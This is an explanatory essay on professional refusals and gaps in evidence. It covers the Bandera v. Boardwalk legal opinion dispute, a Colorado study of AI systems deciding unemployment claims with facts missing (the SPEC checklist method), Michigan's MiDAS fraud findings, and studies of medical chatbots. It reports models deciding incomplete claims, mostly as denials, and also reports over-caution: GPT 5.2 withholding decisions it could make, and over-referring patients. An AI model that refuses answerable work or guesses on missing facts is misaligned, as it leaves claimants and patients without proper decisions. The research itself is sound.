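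In March 2018 the federal energy regulator, FERC, proposed that pipeline partnerships should no longer count an income tax allowance among their costs. Loews asked the law firm Baker Botts for a legal opinion. According to Traynor (2025), in *Bandera Master Fund LP v. Boardwalk Pipeline Partners, LP*, the firm reasoned that removing the allowance must lower maximum rates, because those rates depend on costs that include the allowance.

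The rate calculation behind the opinion left out most of what would determine the rates. FERC, the regulator, hadn't finalized its proposal or decided how to treat the pipelines' deferred taxes, which could push rates in the opposite direction. A pipeline's maximum rate also changes only after someone brings a case before FERC. Barry Sullivan, an expert hired by Baker Botts, thought a case was unlikely for one of Boardwalk's three pipelines and the possibility barely worth mentioning for the other two. He called the calculation "meaningless".

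Baker Botts handled these problems with assumptions. An early draft assumed that the pipelines would bring cases to lower their own rates, which would have been against their interests. A later draft instead assumed that they would charge every customer the maximum rate, although many customers paid less. The final opinion also assumed that FERC wouldn't amend its policy.

Some Baker Botts partners were uneasy about calling the effect "material". Loews had also hired another firm, Skadden, which has a policy of not giving opinions on that question and refused to help. Baker Botts then asked a third firm, Richards Layton, and described the expected fall as 12% to 16% of revenue, although the figures were for costs. A partner there replied that he would have a hard time saying that a permanent 12% was not material. This comes close to opinion shopping, which means asking one adviser after another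 until one gives the wanted answer.

Skadden advised that it would be reasonable to find the Baker Botts opinion "acceptable", which is a weaker claim than saying the opinion was right. The general partner bought out the investors on 18 July 2018 for about $1.5 billion. Hours later, FERC issued its final decisions, which had no ascertainable effect on Boardwalk's maximum rates. An honest prediction can turn out wrong, so this alone didn't discredit the opinion, but the investors sued over how Baker Botts had reached it.

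| Date | Delaware court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Court of Chancery | Baker Botts had not given the opinion in good faith. Investors were awarded about $690 million. |
| December 2022 | Supreme Court | Reversed the award, because the partnership agreement protected the general partner from damages. Did not review the finding of bad faith. |
| September 2024 | Court of Chancery | Repeated its findings about the opinion, but dismissed the remaining claims. |
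| December 2025 | Supreme Court | Found support for the finding of bad faith. Revived the claim that Loews had wrongly interfered with the partnership agreement. |
| January 2026 | Supreme Court | Also revived part of a claim that Loews had unjustly enriched itself. Sent the case back to the Court of Chancery. |

In its January 2026 order in *Bandera Master Fund LP v. Boardwalk Pipeline Partners, LP*, the Delaware Supreme Court left open whether Loews Corporation has to pay anything. If it does, Loews expects to also owe interest from the date of the buyout.

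According to *The Latest Bandera Decision* (2026), a summary for opinion lawyers, the December ruling should settle that legal opinions of this kind must be "fair and objective". The defendants had argued that the first opinion didn't need to be in good faith if a second firm found it acceptable. The court called this "an unacceptable end run around *Williams*". Lawyers therefore have to act in good faith whether they give such an opinion or refuse it. Morris James' *Bandera Master Fund LP v. Boardwalk Pipeline Partners, LP* (2026) reports that the dissenting justices thought it was enough that Baker Botts sincerely believed its opinion, given how it understood the agreement.

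### Telling an honest refusal from a convenient one

In both cases the lawyers reached the conclusion their client wanted. The courts found that Latham had been honest and Baker Botts had not. The main difference was that Baker Botts left drafts and notes showing it had set aside problems raised by its own experts, while there was no comparable evidence from Latham.

A refusal made for convenience may leave less evidence than an opinion given for convenience. A lawyer has to build an argument and write down assumptions that other people can test in order to give an opinion, but needs only one serious doubt to refuse a "should" opinion, and most large deals contain something to doubt.

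A refusal that suits the client is also more suspicious when the legal question is easy. Suppose 10% of lawyers are pliable and always refuse when their client wants them to, while the other 90% decide honestly. On an easy question, where only 5% of the honest lawyers would refuse, there is a 69% chance that a refusal that suits the client came from a pliable lawyer. On a close question, where half of the honest lawyers would refuse, the chance is only 18%. The judge in Williams was therefore right to care whether the tax question was close. But a client who wants a convenient refusal will also do best to find a close question, because a dishonest refusal is hardest to prove there.

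A law firm's reputation is weaker evidence of good faith than the judge in Williams suggested. Latham had a lot to lose by reversing itself in public, but Baker Botts was also a well-known firm with a lot to lose, and by the courts' account it still gave an opinion in bad faith.

Strine's approach is more useful to an outsider because it doesn't require knowing what anyone was thinking. An outsider can ask who first raised the doubt and when, whether the other side heard about it promptly, and whether the adviser seriously looked for a way round it. A good refusal should also include what would change the answer. If the adviser can't name anything, or rejects each fix for a new reason, it becomes more likely that the client's interests explain the refusal.

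An AI system can be tested in a way that no court could test Latham. Someone could give it the same merger documents many times, saying in half of the runs that the user wants to complete the deal and in the other half that the user wants to get out of it. The tax law is the same in both, so if the system refuses much more often in the second half, it is responding to what the user wants.

### Planning for a refusal

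The companies in Williams made their deal conditional on a lawyer's opinion to protect themselves from a tax bill. Cleary Gottlieb's *Tax Opinion Closing Conditions in M&A Transactions Following Delaware Litigation* (2017) points out that such a condition can reduce the tax risk but increase the risk that the deal collapses.

Glasscock wrote that the companies could have chosen an independent expert instead of one side's lawyers, let a court or arbitrator decide, settled the tax question when they signed, or allowed either side to leave only if the tax law changed. They could also have asked for a lower level of confidence, such as "more likely than not". A lawyer who put the chance of success at 55% could then have let the merger go ahead, but the companies would have faced a 45% chance of a tax bill of around $1 billion.

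Contracts that make a lawyer's opinion binding create problems of their own, which opinion lawyers were still discussing at a seminar in November 2025 (Williams & Connolly, 2025).

The most important time for a law firm to consider whether it can give an opinion is before anyone signs. Villa and Singer advise lawyers to ask this question early. *The Latest Bandera Decision* gives similar advice, and warns that clients may later press a firm to give or withhold an opinion. If a firm says no before signing, its client has to do some redrafting. By the time Latham said no, the companies had spent more than six months on the merger, and any answer would have looked like a favour to one of them.

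When the companies in Williams signed, Latham expected to give the opinion, so asking early whether it could wouldn't have been enough. It had never considered how a fall in the price of ETE's units might affect its answer. A firm in that position also needs to ask what changes would prevent it from giving the opinion, and tell both sides while they still want the deal.

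## An AI test case: deciding unemployment claims with facts missing

The lawyers in Williams had the facts and disagreed about the law. When officials decide claims for unemployment benefit, the problem is more often that the file lacks some of the facts the rules list as relevant.

American workers can generally claim unemployment benefits if they lost their job through no fault of their own. An adjudicator compares the worker's account with the employer's and sends out questions if something is missing or disputed. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* that this fact-finding can take weeks. States are therefore keen to speed it up. Ohio uses generative AI to help adjudicators with a 470-page policy manual, according to StateTech's *Ohio Uses Generative AI to Simplify Unemployment Policies, Improve Call Reviews* (2026).

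Afane and colleagues, a team at Stanford, worked with Colorado's labour department to test whether AI systems notice when a file is incomplete.

### Cases with a fact removed

The department let the researchers use its training guide for adjudicators. For each way of losing a job, the guide lists the facts an adjudicator must establish and explains when to ask for more. The researchers used it to write 250 questions about Colorado law. They included everything needed for an answer in 111 of them and left out one to four facts that the outcome depends on in the other 139.

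In one of the study's cases, an employer cut a worker's pay from $35 to $25 an hour. The employer said the cut was permanent and blamed budget constraints. The worker quit within a week. The job usually pays $32 to $38 an hour in that area. Colorado's rules for this kind of case require both that the cut was unreasonable and that the worker objected to it and did not accept the new terms.

The description doesn't mention an objection. The worker may have protested on the first day, or may have agreed to the new rate and then found a better job. Either is consistent with the file, so "eligible" and "ineligible" would both be guesses, even if one is more likely. When a fact like this is missing, "inconclusive" is the correct answer, because a competent adjudicator would ask for the fact before deciding.

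### Four systems that nearly always decided

The researchers tested three general models and NotebookLM, Google's tool for answering questions about documents. They gave all four the same statutes, regulations and guidance. They then gave the three general models stronger instructions to withhold a decision when facts were missing.

| Percentage correct | Complete cases | Inconclusive cases | Complete, stronger instructions | Inconclusive, stronger instructions |
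|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84 | 8 | 90 | 44 |
| Gemini 3 | 90 | 15 | 88 | 65 |
| GPT 5.2 | 85 | 30 | 68 | 90 |
| NotebookLM | 90 | 8 | – | – |

With standard instructions, the systems got 84–90% of the complete cases right but only 15% of the inconclusive ones on average. They did worst when few facts were missing. GPT 5.2 withheld a decision in 70% of the cases with four missing facts, while Sonnet 4.5 and NotebookLM did so in only 7% of the cases with one missing fact.

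Some systems also tended to err in one direction. Sonnet 4.5 declared the worker ineligible in 94 of the 139 inconclusive cases, although none of those cases contained a disqualifying fact. A wrongful denial leaves someone without income while they look for work, and a wrongful approval may lead the agency to demand the money back.

The standard instructions were partly responsible, since they called for a "clear determination" in one paragraph and didn't mention the option of withholding one. But an official in a hurry might well type something similar, and Sonnet 4.5 still decided more than half of the inconclusive cases after the researchers told it not to.

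### Why stronger instructions weren't enough

The stronger instructions told the systems to answer "Inconclusive" when critical information was missing, to check every legal requirement, and not to assume unstated facts. They also told the systems to make exceptions for some routine facts, such as the worker's being available for a new job. Without these exceptions, a system could have answered "Inconclusive" in almost any case.

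GPT 5.2 became much better at spotting incomplete cases, getting about 83 more right, but worse at deciding complete ones, getting about 19 fewer right. It was presumably withholding decisions on cases it could have settled.

A likely reason is that every description leaves something out, so a system told to look for missing information will always find some. The instruction doesn't help it judge which missing facts could change the outcome. In terms of Chow's rule, the instruction lowers the penalty for withholding without making the system any better at telling the cases apart. However, Gemini 3 lost only two points on complete cases and Sonnet 4.5 gained six, so the trade-off isn't equally severe for every model.

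With other prompting techniques, GPT 5.2 mostly showed the same trade-off between accuracy on complete cases and accuracy on inconclusive ones. With the stronger instructions and step-by-step reasoning, it got 87% of complete cases right but only 57% of inconclusive ones. Adding an instruction to look for gaps changed these figures to 74% and 87%.

### SPEC: list the gaps before deciding

The researchers' own method, SPEC (Structured Prompting for Evidence Checklists), doesn't let the system decide until it has written out what a decision would require. It runs a model several times on each case, with a different task each time:

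1. **Find the rules.** The system copies out the relevant passages of the law and the guide in full, without drawing any conclusions.
2. **List the requirements.** It turns those passages into a checklist of legal requirements, factors to consider and principles from past court cases.
3. **Check each item against the facts.** It marks an item as satisfied and quotes the fact that satisfies it, or marks it as unaddressed. It then judges whether each gap is critical, meaning that the law requires the fact or the outcome turns on it.
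4. **Review the checks.** A supervisory step goes through the list again. It can reject an item that an earlier step accepted too easily, or accept one that reasonably follows from the stated facts.
5. **Decide or withhold.** If no critical gap remains, the system decides. Otherwise it answers "inconclusive" and lists the missing facts.

If *R* is the set of requirements and *F* the set of facts in the case, the set of gaps is

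*G* = {*r* in *R* : the facts in *F* do not satisfy *r*},

and the system may decide only when *G* is empty. (In practice, only critical gaps count.) Silence on a point favours neither side. A statement that nobody contradicts counts as established, but if the worker and the employer disagree about something that determines the outcome, the disagreement is itself a gap.

Here is roughly how the checklist would look for the pay cut.

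| Item on the checklist | What the file contains | Gap? |
|---|---|---|
| The worker objected and didn't accept the new terms | The worker quit within a week | Probably. Quitting so soon suggests non-acceptance, but the file mentions no objection |
| The cut applied to everyone in the job, or only to this worker | Nothing | Yes |
| The employer's finances | "Budget constraints" | Partly |
| Whether colleagues accepted the cut | Nothing | Yes |

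The set isn't empty, so the system should withhold a decision and suggest asking whether the worker told anyone that they objected to the new rate, and whether other people in the same job got the same cut. An adjudicator could send these questions out the same day, which makes them far more useful than just "I can't tell".

SPEC got 89% of complete cases right and 89% of inconclusive ones. It ran on Sonnet 4.5, so the fairest comparison is with Sonnet 4.5 under the stronger instructions, which got 90% and 44%. SPEC therefore roughly doubled the share of inconclusive cases that the model identified, while accuracy on complete cases fell by one percentage point.

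Separating the steps seems to matter. When the researchers had the model list, check and review in a single pass, it got 83% of complete cases and 75% of inconclusive ones right. When they merged only the checking and the supervisory review, it got 70% of inconclusive cases right, perhaps because models are bad at evaluating work they haven't finished.

SPEC still decided about 15 of the 139 inconclusive cases too early. It also didn't remove the differences between models, and was more cautious about deciding when running on GPT 5.2 than on Gemini 3.

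### How SPEC compares with an audit

An auditor also has to judge whether the evidence is sufficient before judging what it shows, even when the accounts are very likely right. SPEC's "critical" gaps are similar to material gaps in an audit, since in both cases missing information matters only if it could change something important.

SPEC has no equivalent of the auditor's qualified opinion. One missing critical fact stops the whole decision, which makes sense when a claimant either gets benefits or doesn't. But the system could sometimes give a conditional answer without overreaching, such as "Eligible, provided that the cut was unreasonable and the worker objected before leaving." That is closer to a lawyer's opinion with stated assumptions, and it would show the adjudicator how the outcome depends on the missing facts.

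The bigger difference is in what counts as evidence. SPEC accepts any uncontradicted statement, whereas an auditor is expected to check that the stock exists rather than take management's word for it. SPEC therefore tests whether the stated facts would be enough for a decision if they were true. In an unemployment claim, the employer can contradict the worker, but this protects the agency only if the employer replies.

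Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, found a similar limit in automatic checks on records of decisions. A format check accepted a record whose claim, rule and limits were all blank. More thorough checks could catch some other defects, but a false record passed every check. SPEC checks content as well as format, so it should catch blank answers, but it cannot catch plausible false ones.

### Real claims are messier

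The researchers made the inconclusive cases by removing facts from complete ones, so each gap is clearly defined. In real files, people contradict themselves, describe events vaguely, and disagree about which facts are relevant. The same team wrote the questions and developed the method, so a test on actual claims from another state would be more convincing.

Complete cases are probably rarer in practice, too. When Magesh and colleagues had eight Colorado adjudicators work through 200 past claims, the adjudicators chose to ask for more facts in 87% of them. Afane and colleagues say this suggests that SPEC's advantage would be even larger in real use. That is true compared with the standard instructions. If 87% of cases were inconclusive, Sonnet 4.5 would get about 18% right overall and SPEC 89%. But GPT 5.2 with the stronger instructions would get 87%, because its excessive caution would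 rarely matter. An agency with such a caseload might reasonably choose the simpler method.

The 87% may not apply to most claims, though. All 200 claims came from workers who had quit, and such claims probably need more questions than those from layoffs that the employer doesn't dispute. The adjudicators also worked without their usual time pressure. When a claim is complete, needless questions could leave the worker waiting weeks for money they are owed.

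Finding the gap is also only part of the job. The same trial tested an AI tool that suggested topics and drafted questions for the adjudicators. All eight found it useful, but it saved them an average of only four seconds per questionnaire, and reviewers who didn't know which drafts had involved AI saw no clear improvement in quality. The tool seemed to help the two adjudicators who said it often suggested topics they would have missed. It used a small model that could run on the state's own computers, so a stronger model might do better.

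A checklist helps least with words like "unreasonable". Suppose the worker and the employer answer every question about the 29% pay cut. The worker objected, the whole team got the same cut, the company had just lost its largest customer, and half of the team stayed. Two careful adjudicators could still disagree about whether the cut was unreasonable. SPEC can establish that the relevant factors are known, but someone still has to weigh them. The guide's factors don't all apply in every case, so even deciding whether one is missing takes some judgment.

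Afane and colleagues suggest using SPEC in other legal fields that have similar statutes and guides. SPEC would be harder to use where no one can list the necessary facts in advance, as with the five-day cough.

### Evidence checks in other fields

Later experiments suggest that neither checking for sufficient evidence nor dividing up the work is a reliable fix by itself. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports a test that withheld the evidence for 300 factual claims and supplied only material about other claims. A model with 9 billion parameters still reached a verdict on 43 of the 300. Splitting the work among several roles reduced this to 38, a difference that could be due to chance. When a model three times larger did the auditing, the number fell to 25. How well a supervisory step like SPEC's works may therefore depend on how capable the supervising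 model is.

Depending on the set-up, 63% to 81% of these unsupported verdicts were correct, presumably because the models' training data included information about the claims. This makes the habit hard to notice, since a correct verdict often looks as if it was based on the evidence provided. Unsupported verdicts on unemployment claims would be correct less often, because training data would not show whether a particular worker objected to a pay cut.

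Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Twin Worlds* that checks for sufficient evidence miss this problem, because a model can be given good evidence and still answer from memory. Their method replaces the names in the question and the documents with invented ones. If the model is using the documents, its answer should change to match.

The researchers also tested an existing method that scores whether the evidence is sufficient. On a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-5.1 alone answered 91% correctly. With the score, it abstained on half of the questions and its accuracy fell to 45%. GPT-5.2 had the same problem with complete unemployment claims, though less severely. SPEC may have avoided it because Colorado's guide specifies which facts are needed, while a general sufficiency score has no such list.

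### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

SPEC has no rule for what to do when nobody answers the question, while Michigan's unemployment agency had a rule that counted a failure to answer as proof of fraud.

From October 2013 to August 2015, the agency let a computer system called MiDAS decide by itself whether people had obtained benefits by fraud. MiDAS followed fixed rules and was not a language model. According to the plaintiffs in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, MiDAS took the income an employer had reported for a three-month quarter and spread it evenly over every week. Suppose someone earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, lost the job, and truthfully reported no income for the other eight. MiDAS would assign them $500 of income for every week and flag those eight reports as suspicious.

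It then sent people a multiple-choice questionnaire that asked whether they had intentionally given false information but didn't explain why the agency suspected them. They had ten days to respond. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking once their benefits ended. Failing to return the questionnaire led to a finding of fraud, according to a later appeal ruling, FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*. The agency could then demand the benefits back, plus a penalty of four times the amount.

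Replying didn't always help. The Michigan Supreme Court's opinion in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) describes how the agency told Grant Bauserman in December 2014 that he owed $19,910. He protested in time, but the agency took his tax refund the following June, before reviewing the information he had sent. After the review, it concluded that he had done nothing wrong and returned the money.

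The agency had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud by the time it switched off the automatic decisions. According to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017), the state reviewed 22,427 of these and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93%. The rate for the rest was probably different, since Government Technology reports that about 28,000 further findings had involved some human work and had a lower but still significant error rate.

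A SPEC-style checklist would have prevented most of these findings. Fraud requires that someone knowingly misled the agency, and a quarterly average doesn't show what a person earned in a given week, let alone what they intended. An unanswered questionnaire doesn't show either, especially if the agency can't tell whether the person ever saw it. MiDAS did have a step for gathering facts, but its designers had decided in advance what a missing answer would mean.

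People inside and outside the agency objected for similar reasons. According to FindLaw's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, agency official Stephen Geskey said he had advised against the automatic fraud rules because findings should rest on substantial evidence. In September 2015, the US Department of Labor told the agency that every fraud finding needs a complete investigation and that automated systems are not allowed to make such findings.

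Michigan has since banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies found by a computer. In January 2024, a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). The ban brings a person back into each decision, but the errors in cases that already involved people suggest that human review isn't enough. The reviewer also needs evidence of what the claimant knew, and permission to leave the case undecided when that evidence is missing.

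## Chatbots asked for medical advice

A chatbot asked about a five-day cough normally answers at once, while an unemployment office can wait for the employer's reply before deciding a claim. A GP might say that the cough is probably harmless, put off any tests and explain when to come back. Studies of medical chatbots mostly measure narrower things: how often a chatbot warns that it isn't a doctor or sends people to one, how readily it recommends care, and whether it declines to answer when given the option.

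### "I am not a doctor"

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, counted disclaimers in the answers of models released between 2022 and 2025. They collected 500 medical questions that people commonly search for online and asked each model every question three times. They counted an answer as having a disclaimer only if it included an explicit statement that the model was not a medical professional or was not qualified to give medical advice, so advice to see a doctor didn't count.

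| Models released in | Answers with a disclaimer | Models tested |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| 2023 | 12.4% | GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Grok Beta |
| 2024 | 7.5% | GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Flash and others |
| 2025 | 0.97% | GPT-4.5, Grok 3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet |

The starting point is a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which used disclaimers unevenly. It gave one in 81% of its answers about mental health but in only 0.3% of its answers about drug safety, where a wrong answer can also be dangerous.

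Sharma and colleagues also showed the models 1,500 mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin. They report that the share of answers about these images that included a disclaimer fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure looks too low, because Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the four models from that year, gave a disclaimer for 27% of mammograms, 69% of chest X-rays and 26% of skin photographs. A simple average over the four models is about 10%.

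The disclaimers depended partly on the image. GPT-4 Turbo added one to 34% of its answers about mammograms, but to 52% of those about the scans most suggestive of cancer. Radiologists grade mammograms from 1 (normal) to 5, and grade 3 means "probably benign", for which they usually suggest another scan in about six months. Disclaimers became more common as the grade rose, so they seem to have followed how alarming the image was. If they had expressed doubt, they would probably have been most common around grade 3.

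Sharma and colleagues want developers to put a disclaimer on every medical answer and adapt it to how serious the case is. Adapting the disclaimer is more useful than including one every time, because a warning on every answer is boilerplate.

### "See a professional"

In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) counted both disclaimers and advice to see a professional. They wrote 19 short mental-health cases, each in three versions: a clinician describing a patient, a caregiver describing a loved one, and a person describing themselves. They asked each of 41 models five questions about each version, three times each, and collected 35,055 answers.

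An AI judge found that 85% of the answers advised seeing a professional and 11% said that the model wasn't a doctor or wasn't qualified to advise. The first figure may be a little high, because in a sample of 200 answers, human coders found such advice in 74% and the judge found it in 85%.

The two studies used different questions and different ways of counting, so the 11% doesn't show that disclaimers came back after 2025. It is also an average across 41 models, of which 21 gave a disclaimer in fewer than 2% of their answers, while Qwen 3.5 Plus gave one in 91%. Disclaimer rates showed no clear trend from older models to newer ones.

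Neither behaviour amounts to withholding an opinion, because the answers usually include one. They listed an average of 14 treatments, apps, support organisations or other resources each, and recommended most of them. Someone who reads a list like that and then "talk to a professional" has already received advice. Patients and caregivers got the referral in 95% of answers, so they can learn little from it about whether a chatbot can judge their own case.

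A referral would be a real deferral if the chatbot gave it instead of a judgment and explained why. For example, it could say that it can't tell from a description whether someone's tiredness and low mood come from depression or an underactive thyroid, and that a doctor could check with a blood test.

The models withheld some information from patients, but not consistently. One case described binge-eating disorder, for which American regulators have approved only one drug, lisdexamfetamine. When asked simply what they would recommend, the models included the drug in 92% of answers to clinicians but only 18% of answers to patients. This difference may be justified, because the clinicians' versions of the case always named the diagnosis while the patients' versions often didn't, and the drug can be risky for people with bulimia or anorexia, whose symptoms can sound similar. But when patients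 asked directly about medication, 79% of answers recommended the drug, even though the patients had given no further evidence about their condition.

Some of the advice came closer to a lawyer's qualified opinion. Of 541 answers that mentioned benzodiazepines (sedatives that can cause dependence) for generalised anxiety, 539 warned about dependence, set a time limit or said that the drugs shouldn't be the first choice. Unlike the disclaimer "I am not a doctor", qualifications like these limit an opinion in a way that the reader can use.

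Flathers and colleagues also included two cases that probably needed no treatment, one of ordinary stress and one of grief three weeks after the death of a spouse. When asked what they would recommend, models listed an average of 1.6 interventions for stress and 5.0 for grief, compared with 11.8 across all the cases. They mostly suggested watchful waiting for the stress and often suggested supportive therapy for the grief. Of the 246 answers that also mentioned a specialised therapy for prolonged grief, 211 either suggested it only if the grief persisted or described it as not yet needed.

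Models can recommend waiting, at least when a case is clearly mild. They are less likely to do so when the question assumes that there is something to recommend. Models recommended the meditation app Headspace in 84% of answers when asked whether there were any apps they would suggest for the stress, compared with 6.5% when the question was open. Doctors often have to say no when patients ask a similar question, such as "is there anything I can take for this?"

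### Recommending care by default

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with ten physicians on three yes-or-no decisions: whether a patient should manage at home, whether they should come in, and whether they should get a test, referral or other medical resource. The cases included questions people had posted online, messages from cancer patients and exam-style descriptions. The majority vote of three physicians counted as the right answer.

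The researchers also reworded the cases by changing or removing the patient's gender, or by making the patient sound more emphatic or less sure. The last column below covers only cases in which the physicians' majority decision stayed the same after the rewording.

| | All decisions correct | Visit decisions correct | Visit decisions, "yes" and "no" cases weighted equally | Change after rewording (percentage points) |
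|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 90.5% | 94.0% | 92.5% | +0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 91.7% | 96.4% | 95.3% | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.9% | 92.7% | 90.5% | −13.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.7% | 89.5% | 68.6% | −3.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 78.1% | 82.8% | 80.9% | −14.2 |
| MedGemma-27B | 74.2% | 70.1% | 68.2% | −1.3 |

The physicians' scores are slightly inflated because each physician's own vote helped decide which answer counted as correct. Even so, GPT-4o did at least as well as the physicians on the original cases.

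Physicians rarely made harmful decisions or escalated unnecessarily, the two kinds of error the study tracked. Most of the models escalated unnecessarily more often than the physicians did, and the rewording often made this worse. A high score like Llama's can hide this problem, because always giving the more common answer would have been right about 85% of the time. If most of the patients needed a visit, as seems likely, Llama's two scores for visits imply that it recognised only about four in ten of those who didn't.

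Small changes in wording could lead the models to recommend more care or less. One patient had stomach pain after a spicy lunch, and physicians saw no need for tests. All five models agreed at first. When the patient wrote that the lunch was "possibly spicy" and that they "might have" both diarrhoea and constipation, all five recommended tests or another medical resource. Another patient, who was being treated for cancer, had found swallowing difficult and painful for a week. Physicians wanted to see and test this patient however the message was worded. When the message included a few hedging words, four of the five models recommended neither a visit nor a test.

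Doctors also see patients who sound unsure, but they can ask another question, whereas the models had to answer yes or no straight away. The models also couldn't advise staying at home for a week and coming in if the problem hadn't cleared up, so the study can't show whether they would have suggested a sensible wait if they had been free to. All five models were fairly old by the time the study came out in September 2026.

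Unnecessary escalation has a downside even if each referral looks cautious. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients with the same symptoms, 50 of whom had a serious illness, a chatbot that told everyone to see a doctor would produce 1,000 appointments. Waiting a week would produce 235 if everyone who still had symptoms came back, including 45 of the 50 serious cases. The chatbot would catch the other five sooner but would add 765 appointments. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a week's delay does, which a policy of referring everyone doesn't take into account.

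The tendency to recommend action may extend beyond medicine. In *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI*, Atkinson (2026) gave GPT-4o the records of 800 university students and asked what their adviser should do. According to a rule Atkinson wrote, 70.1% of the students needed no intervention eight weeks into the course. GPT-4o recommended intervening for 73.5%.

This result calls for some caution. Atkinson's rule used the students' final results, which GPT-4o didn't have, so a student who needed no intervention under the rule may still have looked at risk at the time. Atkinson also works for a company developing an alternative system. And the paper contradicts itself. It reports 89.8% accuracy for the same GPT-4o set-up at that point in the course, but if only 29.9% of students needed an intervention and GPT-4o recommended one for 73.5%, it was wrong about at least 43.6% of students,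 and its accuracy can't have been above 56.4%.

Two other set-ups based on GPT-4o also recommended too many interventions at eight weeks, by 28 and 31 percentage points, though one had recommended too few at four weeks. When Atkinson wrote a prompt to discourage unnecessary interventions, the system then recommended too few. GPT 5.2 had a similar problem with the unemployment claims.

### Giving the model a way to decline

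Models may answer too readily because nobody offers them the option to decline. In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this on 17 models, using multiple-choice questions from two medical exams and from a collection of complicated real cases. They replaced the correct answer with an option to decline to choose any of the remaining answers, which they worded in three different ways.

On average, models declined most often when the option to decline was a rejection, less often when it was an admission of ignorance, and least often when it was a request for help. GPT-5.2, the newest model in the test, followed this pattern on the real cases, where it had three wrong answers to choose from.

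| Wording of the option | How often GPT-5.2 chose it | Closest professional equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| "None of the above" | About 50% | Adverse opinion |
| "I don't know" | 25% | Disclaimer of opinion |
| "I need assistance" | 20% | Referral to a colleague |

A model choosing at random among the four options would pick each one 25% of the time. GPT-5.2 picked "I don't know" no more often than chance would predict, and picked asking for help less often than chance. In the remaining cases it picked a wrong answer.

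"None of the above" is a judgment that every listed answer is wrong, and in this test that judgment was correct. A model that had worked out that the right answer was missing might reasonably prefer "None of the above" to "I don't know", so some of the difference between the wordings may be harmless. But that preference can't explain why GPT-5.2 chose a wrong answer in three-quarters of cases when "I don't know" was the only other choice.

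Guo and colleagues then gave the models both "none of the above" and "I don't know" as options, and told them to choose the second if they weren't certain enough to make a diagnosis. On the real cases, the 17 models chose "I don't know" 5% of the time on average and a wrong answer 71% of the time. GPT-5.2 said "I don't know" in fewer than 1% of cases in each of the three sets of questions. For some models, adding the option increased the number of wrong answers.

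Larger models were generally better at choosing the right answer when it was listed, but their ability to decline when it wasn't didn't improve as much. Guo and colleagues suspect that this comes from training models to be helpful, although they didn't test this explanation. Multiple-choice questions may also exaggerate the problem, because models have seen many exam questions, which nearly always list a right answer.

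In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians and nine models marked short answers to 3,800 medical questions. Both groups could mark an answer as correct or incorrect, or abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge it confidently.

| | Agreement with the physicians' consensus | Abstained on the easiest questions | Abstained on the hardest questions |
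|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 88.3% | 2.7% | 13.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 84.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 82.0% | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 78.8% | 4.9% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 69.2% | 5.3% | 7.5% |

(The figures for physicians' abstentions are medians, and individual physicians varied a lot.)

The two models whose judgments were closest to the physicians' never abstained in 19,000 evaluations each. The two that abstained most were the smallest and least accurate, and one of them abstained slightly less on the hardest questions than on the easiest.

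A low abstention rate isn't necessarily a fault. Most of the physicians were neurologists, who had good reason to abstain on questions from distant specialties, whereas language models are trained on text from all specialties. The graders could also see a reference answer. But Gemini 3 Flash disagreed with the physicians' consensus on about 12% of the answers that all ten had marked, and it didn't flag any of them as beyond its competence. Someone using it to mark exams couldn't tell which marks to check first.

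### Measuring chatbots against a safe wait

Waiting is safe only if the patient has a time limit, knows the warning signs and the next step, and someone will notice if they don't come back. A chatbot that tells someone with a five-day cough "this is probably a virus, but see a doctor if you're concerned" gives only a vague next step. In two more sentences, it could add how long the cough should last and which signs mean seeing a doctor the same day.

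In the audit by Flathers and colleagues, nearly all the chatbots' answers to patients and caregivers mentioned a professional, which gives some idea of how often chatbots supply a next step. The audit didn't record whether the answers included when to see one. Advice to seek therapy "if the grief persists" gives some indication of when, but a grieving person may not know whether that means six weeks or a year.

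A chatbot can easily list warning signs, but it must also recognise one when a patient reports it. The patient who had trouble swallowing had already reported a symptom that physicians wanted to investigate, but four models stopped recommending a visit because the patient sounded less certain.

Before waiting, a doctor also asks enough questions to decide whether waiting is safe. *Evaluating Clinical Competencies of Large Language Models with a General Practice Benchmark* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored how well models took a medical history from a simulated patient. The best, OpenAI's o1-preview, scored 55 out of 100, below GPs with less than five years' experience. When a patient had abdominal pain, it didn't ask enough about how bad the pain was, whether it spread, or what made it better or worse. The answers help distinguish appendicitis from a gallbladder infection, and neither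 is safe to leave for two weeks. Newer models may do much better, but the result shows that a model can have a lot of medical knowledge and still not collect the facts it needs.

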